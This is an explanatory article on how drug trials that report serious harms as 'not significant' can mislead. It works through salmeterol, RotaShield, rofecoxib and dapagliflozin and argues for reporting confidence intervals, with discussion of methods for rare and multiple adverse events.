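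The company is paying for a much narrower confidence interval, which could show that any increase in heart attacks is small. That is valuable to patients, but worth little to the company if readers are satisfied with a statement that the increase was not significant, unless a regulator insists on the interval.

None of this shows that companies keep trials small to hide harms. They choose a size that will show a benefit because that is what they have to prove, and small trials are cheaper for academic researchers too. Companies also have reasons to want to find serious harms early, since withdrawing a drug and fighting lawsuits can cost far more than a trial. But the incentive to run small trials doesn't depend on bad intent, because a company that never thinks about rare harms will run the same small trial and write the same sentence about harms.

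### Does the sponsor affect the wording?

There is better evidence that funding affects how authors interpret harms. Golder and Loke (2008) reviewed earlier research in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*. In four evaluations, authors with industry funding were more likely than others to conclude that a drug was safe, even among studies that had found a significant increase in adverse effects. Funding seemed to affect the raw data less, and Golder and Loke thought it might not be a major source of bias there.

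*Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (2007) compared 275 studies funded by the drug's manufacturer with 229 that had no industry funding. The manufacturer-funded studies found significant differences in adverse effects less often. This gap was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for design features such as lower doses, though that doesn't prove it had disappeared. When a study did find a significant harm, the funded authors tended to put a "more favourable clinical interpretation" on it, according to PharmaTimes' *Drug company steroid trials less likely to report adverse events* (2007).

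These comparisons give the strongest evidence about significant harms. We can only infer that sponsorship also affects the wording of non-significant ones, but the inference is easy to accept, because an author willing to call a drug safe after a significant increase in harm would probably do the same after a non-significant one. UCSF (2008) similarly reports that when the data and published conclusions of trials submitted to the FDA didn't match, the mismatches mostly favoured the funder's drug, but those were trials of efficacy. *Room for improvement*, a 2006 survey of reviews of adverse effects, couldn't test whether manufacturers' reviews reached different conclusions, because too many reviews did not disclose their funding.

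Some evidence from outside trial reports comes from articles about varenicline, a stop-smoking drug. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline* (2021) classified these articles by their stance on risks that the FDA had warned about. Among articles with industry funding or authors with financial conflicts of interest, 16 of 22 (73%) minimised the cardiovascular risk, compared with 9 of 22 (41%) among those that declared no conflicts. For psychiatric risk, the figures were 33 of 49 (67%) and 11 of 49 (22%). These differences don't show which side was right about varenicline, or whether the money changed anyone's mind. Companies may prefer to fund people who already think well of their drugs.

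## Which medicines passed early trials without a significant harm and later proved harmful?

Three well-known examples are the asthma drug salmeterol, the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), and RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection. In early trials of each, a serious harm was more common on the medicine than in the control group, but the difference wasn't significant. Researchers described these results in reassuring terms, and later evidence showed that each medicine did cause the harm. The published counts were enough to calculate that a large increase in risk was still possible.

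### Salmeterol: twelve deaths against two

Salmeterol is a beta-agonist that opens the airways for about 12 hours, so patients take it twice a day. Salbutamol, an older beta-agonist, wears off sooner. Doctors already had some reason to worry about beta-agonists, because asthma deaths had risen in the 1960s and again in the 1970s in places where patients used earlier ones heavily.

*Serevent nationwide surveillance study* (Castle and colleagues, 1993) compared salmeterol (brand name Serevent) with salbutamol in 25,180 British patients for 16 weeks. The trial assigned twice as many patients to salmeterol as to salbutamol, and patients kept taking their other asthma medicines. Salmeterol was clearly better by one measure, since 2.91% of patients on it left the trial because of their asthma, compared with 3.79% on salbutamol (p = 0.0002).

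Asthma killed 12 of the roughly 16,800 patients on salmeterol (7.1 per 10,000) and 2 of the roughly 8,400 on salbutamol (2.4 per 10,000), a threefold difference in rate. In their abstract, Castle and colleagues mentioned a "small but non-significant excess mortality" on salmeterol without giving the number of deaths. They concluded that neither drug was associated with more asthma deaths than predicted, and that serious adverse events were "probably due to the disease rather than treatment".

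Neither conclusion addresses the threefold difference between the groups. A randomised control group removes the need to predict how many patients would have died anyway, and a prediction based on other patients could easily be too high or too low. Severe asthma probably explains which patients were most likely to die. But both groups included patients with severe asthma, so severity could explain the difference only if chance had put more of the sickest patients on salmeterol.

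Chance could plausibly explain the higher number of deaths on salmeterol. Twice as many patients took salmeterol, so if the drugs were equally safe, each death had a two-in-three chance of occurring in that group. The probability of at least 12 of the 14 deaths occurring there is about 10.5%. A standard two-sided test, which also counts equally surprising results in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.13. Bias may also have contributed, since more patients left the salbutamol group because of their asthma, and some of them might have died during the trial had they stayed.

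The relative risk is 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, of about 0.7 to 13. The data were therefore compatible with the drug cutting asthma deaths by a third or multiplying them by 13. The upper limit for the absolute difference was about 10 extra deaths per 10,000 patients in 16 weeks.

A trial of 25,000 people was large enough to settle the question for withdrawals due to asthma, of which there were about 800, but not for asthma deaths. There were only 14 deaths, and even a split of 13 to 1 would have been borderline for significance.

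### SMART

The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, began a second trial in the United States in 1996, the Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial (SMART). Patients added either salmeterol or a placebo to their usual treatment for 28 weeks. They saw a doctor once, at the start, and researchers then telephoned them every four weeks (Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006, *The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial*).

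The main outcome combined deaths from any respiratory cause with episodes in which a patient needed a breathing tube and a ventilator. The researchers wanted to show that salmeterol raised the rate of these events by no more than 40%, and calculated that they would need about 238 events. They first planned to enroll 30,000 patients. Halfway to that number, events were occurring at about half the expected rate, so they doubled the target to 60,000.

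In September 2002, the trial's independent safety board reviewed results from 25,858 patients. In *Misleading data Analyses in Salmeterol (Serevent) Study*, a letter to the *Lancet*, Lurie and Wolfe (2005) report that the board gave the company a choice between enrolling at least 10,000 more patients than planned and stopping the trial and publishing the findings as quickly as possible. The company stopped the trial. Nelson and colleagues, two of whom worked for GlaxoSmithKline, attribute the decision to early findings in African Americans and difficulty enrolling patients.

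The final count covered 26,355 patients. The main outcome occurred in 50 people on salmeterol and 36 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.40 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.14). This was not significant, although the best estimate was the 40% increase the trial was designed to rule out. Asthma deaths, a secondary outcome, were significantly more frequent on salmeterol, with 13 deaths compared with 3 on placebo, a relative risk of 4.37 (1.25 to 15.34).

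So the threefold excess in the British trial was probably real, and the trial's estimate of the harm seems to have been about right. SMART's estimate lies well inside the interval that a reader could have calculated in 1993. The absolute figures are even closer, with about 3 extra asthma deaths per 100,000 patients per week in both trials. They aren't strictly comparable, because one trial used salbutamol as the control and the other used a placebo.

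In August 2003 the FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on salmeterol's label, describing a "small but significant increase in asthma-related deaths". That October the company called the interim analysis "inconclusive" at a medical conference. An official notice, *2003 Safety Alert* (2003), had used the same word. The word had some basis, because the trial's rules set a stricter significance cut-off of 0.01 for interim results, and the difference in asthma deaths did not pass it. But the trial was over, and "inconclusive" was a poor summary of a fourfold excess of deaths that was similar to an earlier threefold one. The full paper appeared in January 2006, more than three years after the safety board had asked for quick publication.

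### How to lose a significant result

SMART had only 16 asthma deaths, so almost any way of dividing them or adding other deaths to them could make the difference non-significant. The table shows several comparisons that Nelson and colleagues published.

| Asthma deaths in SMART | Salmeterol | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, 28 weeks | 13 | 3 | 4.37 (1.25 to 15.34) |
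| All patients, plus the next six months | 15 | 6 | 2.50 (0.97 to 6.44) |
| White patients | 6 | 1 | 5.82 (0.70 to 48.4) |
| African American patients | 7 | 1 | 7.26 (0.89 to 58.9) |
| Recruited through advertising, 1996–1999 | 10 | 3 | 3.37 (0.93 to 12.3) |
| Recruited by the trial's doctors, 2000–2003 | 3 | 0 | Can't be calculated |

The row with six extra months caused a dispute. Lurie and Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, complained that GlaxoSmithKline had sent the FDA only the data that included those months, without saying so. The agency had assumed that the data covered only the 28 weeks of treatment, until it asked in April 2004. The company had added the extra months to its analysis plan after seeing the interim results. Nelson and colleagues describe the longer analysis as planned, and argue that some patients might have kept using their inhalers after week 28, because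 nobody strictly enforced the return of the inhalers.

Some patients may well have done so, but many others would have stopped, and investigators weren't asked to look actively for events after the trial. In those six months there were two more asthma deaths in the salmeterol group and three in the placebo group. Adding a period with little or no exposure to a drug pulls the relative risk towards 1, as adding short trials does in a study of cancer. Here it moved the lower confidence limit from 1.25 to 0.97.

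Among white patients, six died of asthma on salmeterol and one on placebo, a relative risk of almost 6. Nelson and colleagues report that this difference was not significant, but the ratio was nearly the same as among African Americans, so the result is not evidence that salmeterol was safe for white patients. They also stress that the excess occurred largely in African Americans. The data suggest this for the main outcome, with 20 events on salmeterol against 5 on placebo in African Americans, and 29 against 28 in white patients.

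Even the choice of formula affected whether the result was statistically significant. For asthma deaths and life-threatening asthma episodes combined, there were 37 cases on salmeterol and 22 on placebo. Nelson and colleagues used a method that allows for patients who left early and got a relative risk of 1.71 (1.01 to 2.89), which is significant. Lurie and Wolfe give the simple ratio, 1.68 (0.99 to 2.85), which isn't. The drug's safety doesn't depend on whether the lower limit is just above or just below 1.

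### Did inhaled steroids remove the risk?

Beta-agonists such as salmeterol open the airways but do little about the inflammation that narrows them. One theory was that salmeterol made patients feel better while their untreated inflammation got worse. If so, inhaled steroids, which treat the inflammation, might protect them.

Among the 47% of patients using inhaled steroids at the start of SMART, 4 died of asthma on salmeterol and 3 on placebo. Among the rest, 9 died of asthma on salmeterol and none on placebo. Many people would conclude that salmeterol is dangerous alone and safe with a steroid.

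The second half of that reading again treats a non-significant result as evidence of safety. For patients on steroids, the relative risk was 1.35, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 6.04, so a sixfold increase in deaths was still possible. Nelson and colleagues grouped patients by whether they were using steroids at the start of the trial, but they had not designed SMART to study steroids and made the comparison only after seeing the results. They called it inadequate for drawing conclusions.

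Cochrane's *Does daily treatment with salmeterol result in more serious adverse events*, a systematic review, combined individual patient data from SMART and the British trial. The odds ratio for asthma death, which is almost the same as the relative risk when an event is this rare, was 6.15 (1.73 to 21.84) in patients not taking inhaled steroids and 2.03 (0.82 to 5.00) in those taking them. The reviewers wrote that the interval for patients taking steroids "cannot rule in or out" an increase, and that they couldn't conclude that steroids abolish the risk.

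A test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.16, even though they look very different. So the data didn't firmly show that steroids made a difference, and they didn't show that salmeterol was harmless with steroids. They did make steroids look like a sensible precaution. *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety* (Hernández, Avila and colleagues, 2014) notes that in 2010 the FDA required labels to warn against using salmeterol and similar drugs without an inhaled steroid. The limbic reported that a later trial in 11,679 patients, all taking a steroid, found no asthma deaths and nearly equal rates of serious asthma events with and without salmeterol. The BMJ reported a warning that the trial had excluded patients with the most severe and unstable asthma.

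Smaller trials were unlikely to record enough asthma deaths to show whether salmeterol increased them. When researchers pooled 215 of the manufacturer's salmeterol trials, with more than 106,000 patients, they found 35 asthma deaths. Thirty were in SMART and the British trial, and only five were in the other 213 trials. Researchers could truthfully have reported no significant difference in asthma deaths for almost every one of those 213 trials, and most had no asthma deaths.

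### RotaShield: five cases against one

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in babies. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine sold in the United States, was introduced in 1998. The harm was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. This sometimes happens to babies who have had no vaccine, and it can be fatal without quick treatment.

In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated babies had intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was far from statistically significant. Rennels and colleagues reported these results in 1998 in a paper whose title began "Lack of an apparent association".

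The relative risk was 2.3, with an interval from about 0.3 to 20 by the simple method used for salmeterol. More exact methods give a higher upper limit. In absolute terms, the vaccine could have done anything from preventing 3 cases per 10,000 babies to causing 9. The timing was also a clue, because three of the five vaccinated babies who became ill did so about a week after a dose.

Health officials took the cases more seriously than the paper's title might suggest. RotaShield's package insert listed intussusception as a possible adverse reaction, and the committee that advises the US government on vaccines asked for monitoring once the vaccine was in use. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases in vaccinated babies, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, little more than a year after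 it was licensed.

A large study then compared babies who had had intussusception with similar babies who hadn't. It found the risk was about 20 times higher than normal between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. The researchers estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 babies vaccinated, and later estimates settled at around 1 in 10,000. All these figures are well within the range that the early trials had not ruled out.

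The early trials had almost no chance of detecting such a risk by comparing total cases between arms. If 2.2 in 10,000 babies have intussusception without the vaccine, as in the placebo group, and a vaccine causes one more case per 10,000, a trial would need about 417,000 babies in each arm to detect the increase, according to the sample size formula. Monitoring after licensing detected the risk because so many babies were vaccinated and the extra cases clustered shortly after a dose, where they stood out.

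### Rotavirus vaccines after RotaShield

The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, had to show that their products didn't carry the same risk of intussusception. To test for it, they enrolled more than 60,000 babies in each trial, making these two of the largest vaccine trials ever conducted before licensing. A few thousand would have been enough to show that the vaccines prevented severe diarrhoea.

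The RotaTeq trial had about 34,000 babies in each group. An independent committee checked cases of intussusception as they occurred and could stop the trial if too many were in vaccinated babies. At the end, the upper confidence limit for the relative risk had to be no higher than 10. The limit was this high because the researchers most needed to rule out an increase like RotaShield's, which was about twentyfold in the two weeks after the first dose.

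Within 42 days of any dose, 6 vaccinated babies and 5 given placebo had intussusception. The reported relative risk was 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The relative risk differs from 6 divided by 5 because the researchers adjusted it for the repeated checks. The trial met its target, though a sixfold increase in risk was still possible.

The timing was more reassuring, because no vaccinated baby had intussusception in the 42 days after the first dose, when RotaShield had caused most of its cases. By the rule of three, no cases in 34,000 babies puts the upper limit of the risk at about 1 in 11,000. If the vaccine had carried RotaShield's risk as first estimated, the researchers would have expected about 4 to 7 extra cases.

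In the Rotarix trial, 6 vaccinated babies and 7 on placebo had intussusception within 31 days of a dose. That was 0.3 fewer cases per 10,000 vaccinated babies, with a confidence interval from 2.9 fewer to 2.2 more. An extra 2.2 cases per 10,000 is about 1 in 4,600, so this comparison could rule out a risk much larger than RotaShield's, but not one equal to it.

After millions of babies had received the new vaccines, monitoring found that they slightly raise the risk of intussusception. The CDC estimates one extra case for every 20,000 to 100,000 vaccinated American babies. Neither trial could have detected an increase that small, and neither result conflicts with it. Rotavirus vaccines prevent far more serious illness than they cause, and health authorities still recommend them. But it was wrong to conclude from the two trials that the vaccines never cause intussusception.

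### Rofecoxib: five heart attacks against one

Merck began selling rofecoxib in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. Its ADVANTAGE trial compared the two for 12 weeks in 5,557 patients with osteoarthritis. The 2003 paper reported five heart attacks on rofecoxib and one on naproxen, and described the difference as not significant.

If both drugs carried the same risk, six heart attacks would split five to one or more unevenly in about 22% of such trials. The relative risk was about 5, with an interval from 0.6 to 43. The clopidogrel trial also had five cases against one for minor bleeding, which gave almost exactly the same figures with about a thirtieth of the patients.

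The published count was also incomplete. In 2005, documents from lawsuits against Merck showed that three other patients on rofecoxib had died of cardiac causes. Including them would have made the count eight heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths against one. If the drugs were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 4%, so the difference that the paper reported as non-significant would have been significant.

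A stronger warning already existed when the paper came out. VIGOR, a trial published in 2000 of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, had found significantly more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. This had some basis, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, somewhat as aspirin does. Testing it required comparing rofecoxib with a placebo.

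In 2001, Merck scientists and outside cardiologists pooled 23 trials of rofecoxib with more than 28,000 patients. They counted heart attacks, strokes and some categories of death together. The relative risk of these events on rofecoxib was 0.84 (0.51 to 1.38) compared with placebo, and they concluded there was no evidence of an excess. Compared with naproxen it was 1.69 (1.07 to 2.69), a difference they attributed to naproxen's effect on clotting.

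The placebo comparison was much better evidence than ADVANTAGE, because its interval was fairly narrow and a doubling of the risk was well outside it. Yet in 2004 another trial, APPROVe, found roughly a doubling. It tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and 2,586 patients were assigned to take the drug or a placebo for three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots occurred in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11, p = 0.008), and Merck took the drug off the market that September.

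For rofecoxib, calculating the confidence interval would have helped a reader of ADVANTAGE but could have misled a reader of the pooled analysis, because the interval allows only for chance. It doesn't account for treating patients too briefly or for studying people who differ from those who will later take the drug. The pooled trials covered about 14,000 patient-years, an average of six months per patient. In APPROVe, the researchers reported that the two groups began to diverge only after 18 months. Critics disputed that and thought the risk might have begun much earlier, so the length of treatment may be only part of the explanation.

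The delay probably harmed a very large number of people. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied relative risks from studies to everyone who took the drug, so the estimate could be far off, but even a tenth of it would be at least 8,800 cases.

### How often is a non-significant excess real?

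These three medicines can't be used to estimate how often an early excess of harm is real, because they are well known for having proved harmful. A drug that had five heart attacks against one in the comparison group in an early trial, and was later found to be safe, would attract little attention. Researchers would have to collect every trial with a similar excess, including the forgotten ones, and check what later studies found.

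Many non-significant signals of harm must be false alarms. If 20 drugs that were as safe as their comparators had been tested in the same way as salmeterol, about two would have had a split of deaths at least as unfavourable as 12 to 2. Most trials also record dozens of other adverse events, which would produce more false alarms.

Dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug, seems to have been one of these false alarms. In its early trials, 10 of 6,045 patients on the drug developed bladder cancer, compared with 1 of 3,512 in the control groups. The FDA refused to approve it in 2012, partly because of the bladder cancers, but approved it two years later. The DECLARE trial followed 17,160 patients for about four years. Bladder cancer occurred in 26 patients on dapagliflozin and 45 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.57 (0.35 to 0.93). Luck may also explain part of that difference, and four years is a short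 time for a cancer to develop, but the result is hard to reconcile with a drug that causes many bladder cancers.

Dapagliflozin looked worse in its early counts than salmeterol had. Its relative risk was nearly 6, compared with 3 for salmeterol, and the same standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for dapagliflozin and 0.13 for salmeterol. A reader guessing from these counts which drug was dangerous would probably have picked dapagliflozin, but the dangerous drug was salmeterol.

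## What does a confidence interval show that "not significant" hides?

In the early counts, the confidence interval for the relative risk of asthma death on salmeterol ran from about 0.7 to 13, and the interval for bladder cancer on dapagliflozin ran from about 0.7 to 45. These ranges couldn't have revealed in advance that salmeterol was dangerous and dapagliflozin probably wasn't. But they made it clear that the trials hadn't settled either question, whereas "not significant" easily gives the impression that they had.

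The simplest remedy is for researchers to report the estimated effect on each important harm with its confidence interval. The upper limit is roughly the largest harm consistent with the data. A larger harm is possible but would fit the data poorly. Doctors and patients can ask whether a harm of that size would change their decision, which they can't judge from a p-value.

### Two harms with nearly the same p-value

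*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), the current guideline on reporting harms, uses a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide as an example. In the trial, 4,717 patients took albiglutide and 4,715 took a placebo. The table shows two of the harms, with the published relative risks and other figures calculated from the counts.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Serious gastrointestinal events |
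|---|---|---|
| Patients affected on albiglutide | 6 | 92 |
| Patients affected on placebo | 5 | 87 |
| p-value for "no difference" | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Relative risk (95% interval) | 1.20 (0.37 to 3.93) | 1.06 (0.79 to 1.41) |
| p-value for "the drug doubles the risk" | 0.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Extra cases per 1,000 patients (95% interval) | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.6) | 1.1 (−4.5 to 6.6) |

The relative risks show a clear difference between two results that would look equally reassuring to a reader who had only the first row of p-values. For serious gastrointestinal events, the trial nearly ruled out a doubling of the risk, and the largest increase reasonably compatible with the data is about 40%. For pancreatic cancer, the data are compatible with the drug quadrupling the risk or cutting it by more than half, so the trial provides very little evidence about the drug's effect on that risk.

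The last row seems to reverse this. In absolute terms, the trial put a tighter limit on the extra risk of pancreatic cancer, at most about 1.6 extra cases per 1,000 patients, compared with 6.6 for gastrointestinal events. Pancreatic cancer was so rare in the trial that even a fourfold risk would add few cases.

Experts differ on whether to use ratios or absolute differences. Junqueira and colleagues prefer absolute differences for rare events, because a dramatic ratio can reflect a tiny change in risk. Singh and Loke report a general consensus in favour of ratios when researchers pool trials, because methods based on absolute differences are more likely to miss a harm. These positions are compatible, since a ratio is better for finding out whether a drug causes a harm and an absolute difference is better for deciding whether to take it. A ratio is also more useful for patients unlike those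 in the trial. For patients whose risk of pancreatic cancer was already 10 per 1,000, the upper limit would be 29 extra cases per 1,000 if the same relative risk applied.

### Painkillers and atrial fibrillation

Intervals also help readers compare studies. Rofecoxib was one of the anti-inflammatory painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, and researchers have asked whether these drugs cause atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. A study in northern Denmark compared 32,602 patients who had a first hospital diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or a related disorder, atrial flutter, with 325,918 people of the same age and sex. Current use of COX-2 inhibitors was associated with a 27% higher rate of atrial fibrillation or flutter (95% confidence interval 20% to 34%).

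Chao and colleagues later concluded that use of these drugs "was not significantly related to atrial fibrillation occurrence", except in patients with chronic kidney or lung disease. Schmidt and Rothman (2014) objected in *Mistaken inference caused by reliance on and misinterpretation of a significance test* that the new estimate was nearly the same as one from earlier research, and that the two seemed to conflict only because the earlier one was significant.

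Two studies can appear to conflict in this way even when they find the same effect. A second study with a twenty-fifth as much data as the Danish one might also find a 27% increase. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the smaller study's confidence interval would be five times as wide on the logarithmic scale used for ratios. It would run from a 4% decrease to a 67% increase, with a p-value of about 0.09. One team would report that COX-2 inhibitors are associated with atrial fibrillation, and the other would report that they aren't. To show a real conflict, researchers have to compare the two estimates directly, and here the difference between them is zero.

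The exception for kidney and lung disease makes it easy to repeat the mistake within a single study, as the split by inhaled steroids did in SMART. Junqueira and colleagues warn that very few trials have the power to detect differences between subgroups, especially differences in harms.

Recent reviews still report that a drug was not associated with a harm without giving the confidence interval. *Exploring Anti-Inflammatory Treatment as Upstream Therapy in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) cites a Swedish study of 7 million people in which etoricoxib, a COX-2 inhibitor, was associated with atrial fibrillation, with a hazard ratio of 1.35 (1.19 to 1.54). The review then states that celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, was not, but gives no figures. Without the interval, readers can't tell whether the study ruled out a 35% increase for celecoxib or had too few users to do so.

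None of this proves that the drugs cause atrial fibrillation. The Danish study didn't assign painkillers at random, and people who take them differ from people who don't. Adjusting for age, sex and known risk factors lowered the estimated increase from 50% to 27%, and unknown risk factors might explain some of what remains. The increase was largest, at 71%, in people who had just started a COX-2 inhibitor. That could mean that the drugs act quickly, or that some people started taking them for the early symptoms of an illness that also disturbs the heart. Even a narrow confidence interval doesn't account for errors of this kind.

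### What the guidelines ask for

Since 1998, the FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* has recommended reporting harms mainly with descriptive summaries, adding confidence intervals where these aid interpretation. It gives p-values a smaller role, to examine one difference of particular interest or to flag differences that deserve a closer look.

Under the more specific guideline by Junqueira and colleagues, researchers should report the result in each group and the estimated effect with its interval, in both relative and absolute terms, for every harm they planned to study as an outcome. They should report a count of zero instead of leaving the harm out. P-values may appear as well, but "results should not be reported solely as P values".

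Junqueira and colleagues are more cautious about harms that researchers didn't look for systematically, for which they consider p-values of little relevance and confidence intervals only sometimes useful. If a trial records headaches only when patients happen to mention them, a narrow interval describes how often patients mention headaches, which may be quite different from how often they have them.

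*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the general guideline for trial reports, incorporates parts of the harms guideline. Under its checklist, authors should report an estimate and an interval for each primary and secondary outcome, but for harms in general they need only report "all harms or unintended events in each group". A harm that nobody planned to study is usually not one of the trial's outcomes, so authors can satisfy this item by printing two counts. The counts are still much better than a sentence about significance, because readers can, though few will, calculate an interval from them, as they could have done for salmeterol.

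Singh and Loke recommend judging a possible hazard by the width of the confidence interval, and particularly its upper limit, in light of the drug's benefit. They also warn against dismissing small effects, such as an 8% increase in the risk of diabetes on cholesterol-lowering statins, which they consider potentially important for public health whether or not it is significant. If 5% of patients would have developed diabetes anyway, an 8% increase means 4 extra cases per 1,000 patients, or 4,000 per million. To rule out an effect that small, a trial would need an upper limit below 1.08, which hardly any single drug trial could achieve.

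### Using an interval as a significance test

Many readers only check whether a confidence interval includes "no difference". This uses the interval as a significance test and ignores everything else it shows. For example, a trial report can give the albiglutide interval for pancreatic cancer, note that it includes 1, and conclude that the drug doesn't cause pancreatic cancer.

No format can prevent this, but authors can make it harder by stating the interval's limits in words. A sentence such as "The data are compatible with anything from a 63% decrease to a nearly fourfold increase" is difficult to read as reassurance. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* (2017), a review of how researchers use significance thresholds, likewise argues that researchers should use the estimate and its interval to judge how large an effect could be.

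The 95% level is also only a convention. With a 90% interval, the upper limit for pancreatic cancer on albiglutide would be 3.2 instead of 3.9, and with a 99% interval it would be 5.7. For serious gastrointestinal events, the upper limits at 90%, 95% and 99% are 1.35, 1.41 and 1.55. At all three levels, the trial rules out a large increase in serious gastrointestinal events but not in pancreatic cancer. There is a good case for a higher level when the harm is fatal and the drug's benefit is small. Researchers should choose the level before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the most reassuring limit.

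### When there are very few cases

The usual formulas for confidence intervals are approximations that work well with dozens of cases but badly with two or three. One trial compared holding newborn babies sitting up with holding them lying down during a lumbar puncture. Doctors had to abandon the first attempt in 2 of 543 babies held sitting and 1 of 533 held lying down because the baby's breathing or heart rate deteriorated. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (2025) reproduces the result as a risk ratio of 1.96, with an interval from 0.17 to 22.08.

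Even that very wide interval is probably too narrow. Two of the three cases were in the sitting group, and an exact method calculates how strongly the odds could favour that group given this split. If each case had a 99.16% chance of being a sitting baby, there would be a 97.5% chance that all three were and a 2.5% chance that two or fewer were, which sets the upper limit. A 99.16% chance means odds of about 118 to 1, or a relative risk of about 116 after allowing for the slightly different group sizes. The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower limit of about 0.1, so the trial provided almost no information about this harm.

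The usual formula for the difference between two rates fails when neither group has any cases. In the albiglutide trial, nobody in either group developed thyroid cancer. The formula estimates uncertainty from the observed rates, so when both are zero it gives an interval from zero to zero, as if the trial had proved that the drug adds no risk. An exact calculation for the albiglutide group alone allows a rate of up to about 0.8 per 1,000.

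Exact methods have a drawback too. Their 95% intervals are usually somewhat too wide, because cases come in whole numbers and the method must guarantee including the true value at least 95% of the time. In their review of methods for adverse events, Phillips and colleagues list several alternatives, including one that adds a single imaginary case to the data. For harms, an interval that is slightly too wide seems better than one that is slightly too narrow.

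### Hundreds of kinds of adverse event

A large trial may record hundreds of kinds of adverse event, so false alarms add up. With 200 kinds, a harmless drug would show about ten significant differences by chance, and about five of those would count against it. (For very rare events the number is lower, because one or two cases can't reach significance.)

Confidence intervals can still mislead a reader who treats every upper limit as a guarantee. Among 200 separate 95% intervals, about ten will miss the true value. About five of those will have an upper limit that is too low, and the reader has no way of knowing which ones.

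The traditional correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a difference would need a p-value below 0.00025. This protects the drug from nearly all false alarms, but it puts patients at risk because the trial is more likely to miss real harms. A trial that had an 80% chance of detecting a particular harm would now have only about a 20% chance. In the invented arthritis trial, six heart attacks on the drug and none on placebo were enough for significance. After the correction, it would take thirteen on the drug and none on placebo.

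Phillips and colleagues argue that a false alarm is less of a problem if it leads only to closer monitoring in later trials, and they quote the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s statistical guidelines, which accept a false positive rate above 5% for harms. Accepting more false positives is reasonable for monitoring, but it would be a poor rule for withdrawing a drug, since patients could lose a useful treatment because of a chance imbalance between trial groups.

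As a compromise, some statisticians have proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged differences that are false alarms. The albiglutide table in the harms guideline lists 17 harms, and researchers can calculate a relative risk for 16. Three are significant at the usual cut-off. Patients on albiglutide had more reactions at the injection site (86 against 29), fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar (31 against 55) and fewer very high readings on a liver test (6 against 17). With the traditional correction for 16 tests, only the injection-site reactions remain significant.

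To hold the false discovery rate to 10%, the researchers would rank the 16 p-values from smallest to largest. They would compare the smallest with 0.10 ÷ 16, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, then flag every difference up to the last one that passes. Low blood sugar ranks second and passes, with a p-value of about 0.010 against a threshold of 0.0125. The liver result ranks third and fails, with about 0.028 against 0.019, and no later result passes. The method is less strict than the traditional correction, but it still ranks harms by p-value, so it does little to help detect a rare one.

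### Graphs and hierarchical models

Other methods are designed to show the whole pattern of harms. Of the 73 methods that Phillips and colleagues found, 20 were graphs. A volcano plot shows each kind of adverse event as a circle, with larger circles for events that more patients had. The horizontal position shows the difference between the groups, and the vertical position shows the p-value, with the smallest p-values at the top. A reader can look at dozens of harms at once and see whether most of them were more common in the drug group.

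But a volcano plot can make the harms that matter most here easy to miss. A rare harm with five cases against one has a large p-value, so its small circle sits near the bottom, where few people will look. A dot plot avoids this by giving each harm its own line, with the rates in the two groups on one side and the relative risk with its interval on the other. Readers can then easily see which harms the trial revealed least about, because those have the widest intervals. *Visualising harms in publications of randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Cro and colleagues, 2022) gives consensus recommendations on graphs for trial reports. With any graph, readers still have to judge by eye what counts as a warning.

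Bayesian hierarchical models give a more definite answer. A Bayesian analysis starts with assumptions about how likely different effects are and updates them with the data. Berry and Berry proposed a version for adverse events in 2004. Their model groups harms by body system and assumes that a drug tends to have similar effects on related harms, so data on one harm also inform the estimates for related ones. For each harm, the model gives the probability that it is more common on the drug.

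In a simplified example, a trial finds three times as many cases of one stomach complaint on the drug, but so few cases overall that the logarithm of the relative risk has a standard error of 0.6. The model assumes that true effects on stomach complaints vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale. It therefore gives the observed result a weight of 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.6²), or 20%, and the average of the related complaints a weight of 80%. If the drug has no effect on the related complaints on average, the estimated relative risk falls from 3 to about 1.25. If it doubles their risk on average, the estimate is about 2.2. The excess looks more like a real effect, and less like chance, when related complaints also increase.

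This reduces false alarms without a blanket correction, but it assumes that related harms behave alike. Phillips and colleagues advise researchers to check how far their results change under other assumptions. They did not compare the performance of the 73 methods, and they recommend none in particular. For RotaShield, a model of this kind might well have grouped intussusception, a bowel disorder, with diarrhoea, which the vaccine prevented. The five cases against one would then have looked even less alarming than they did on their own.

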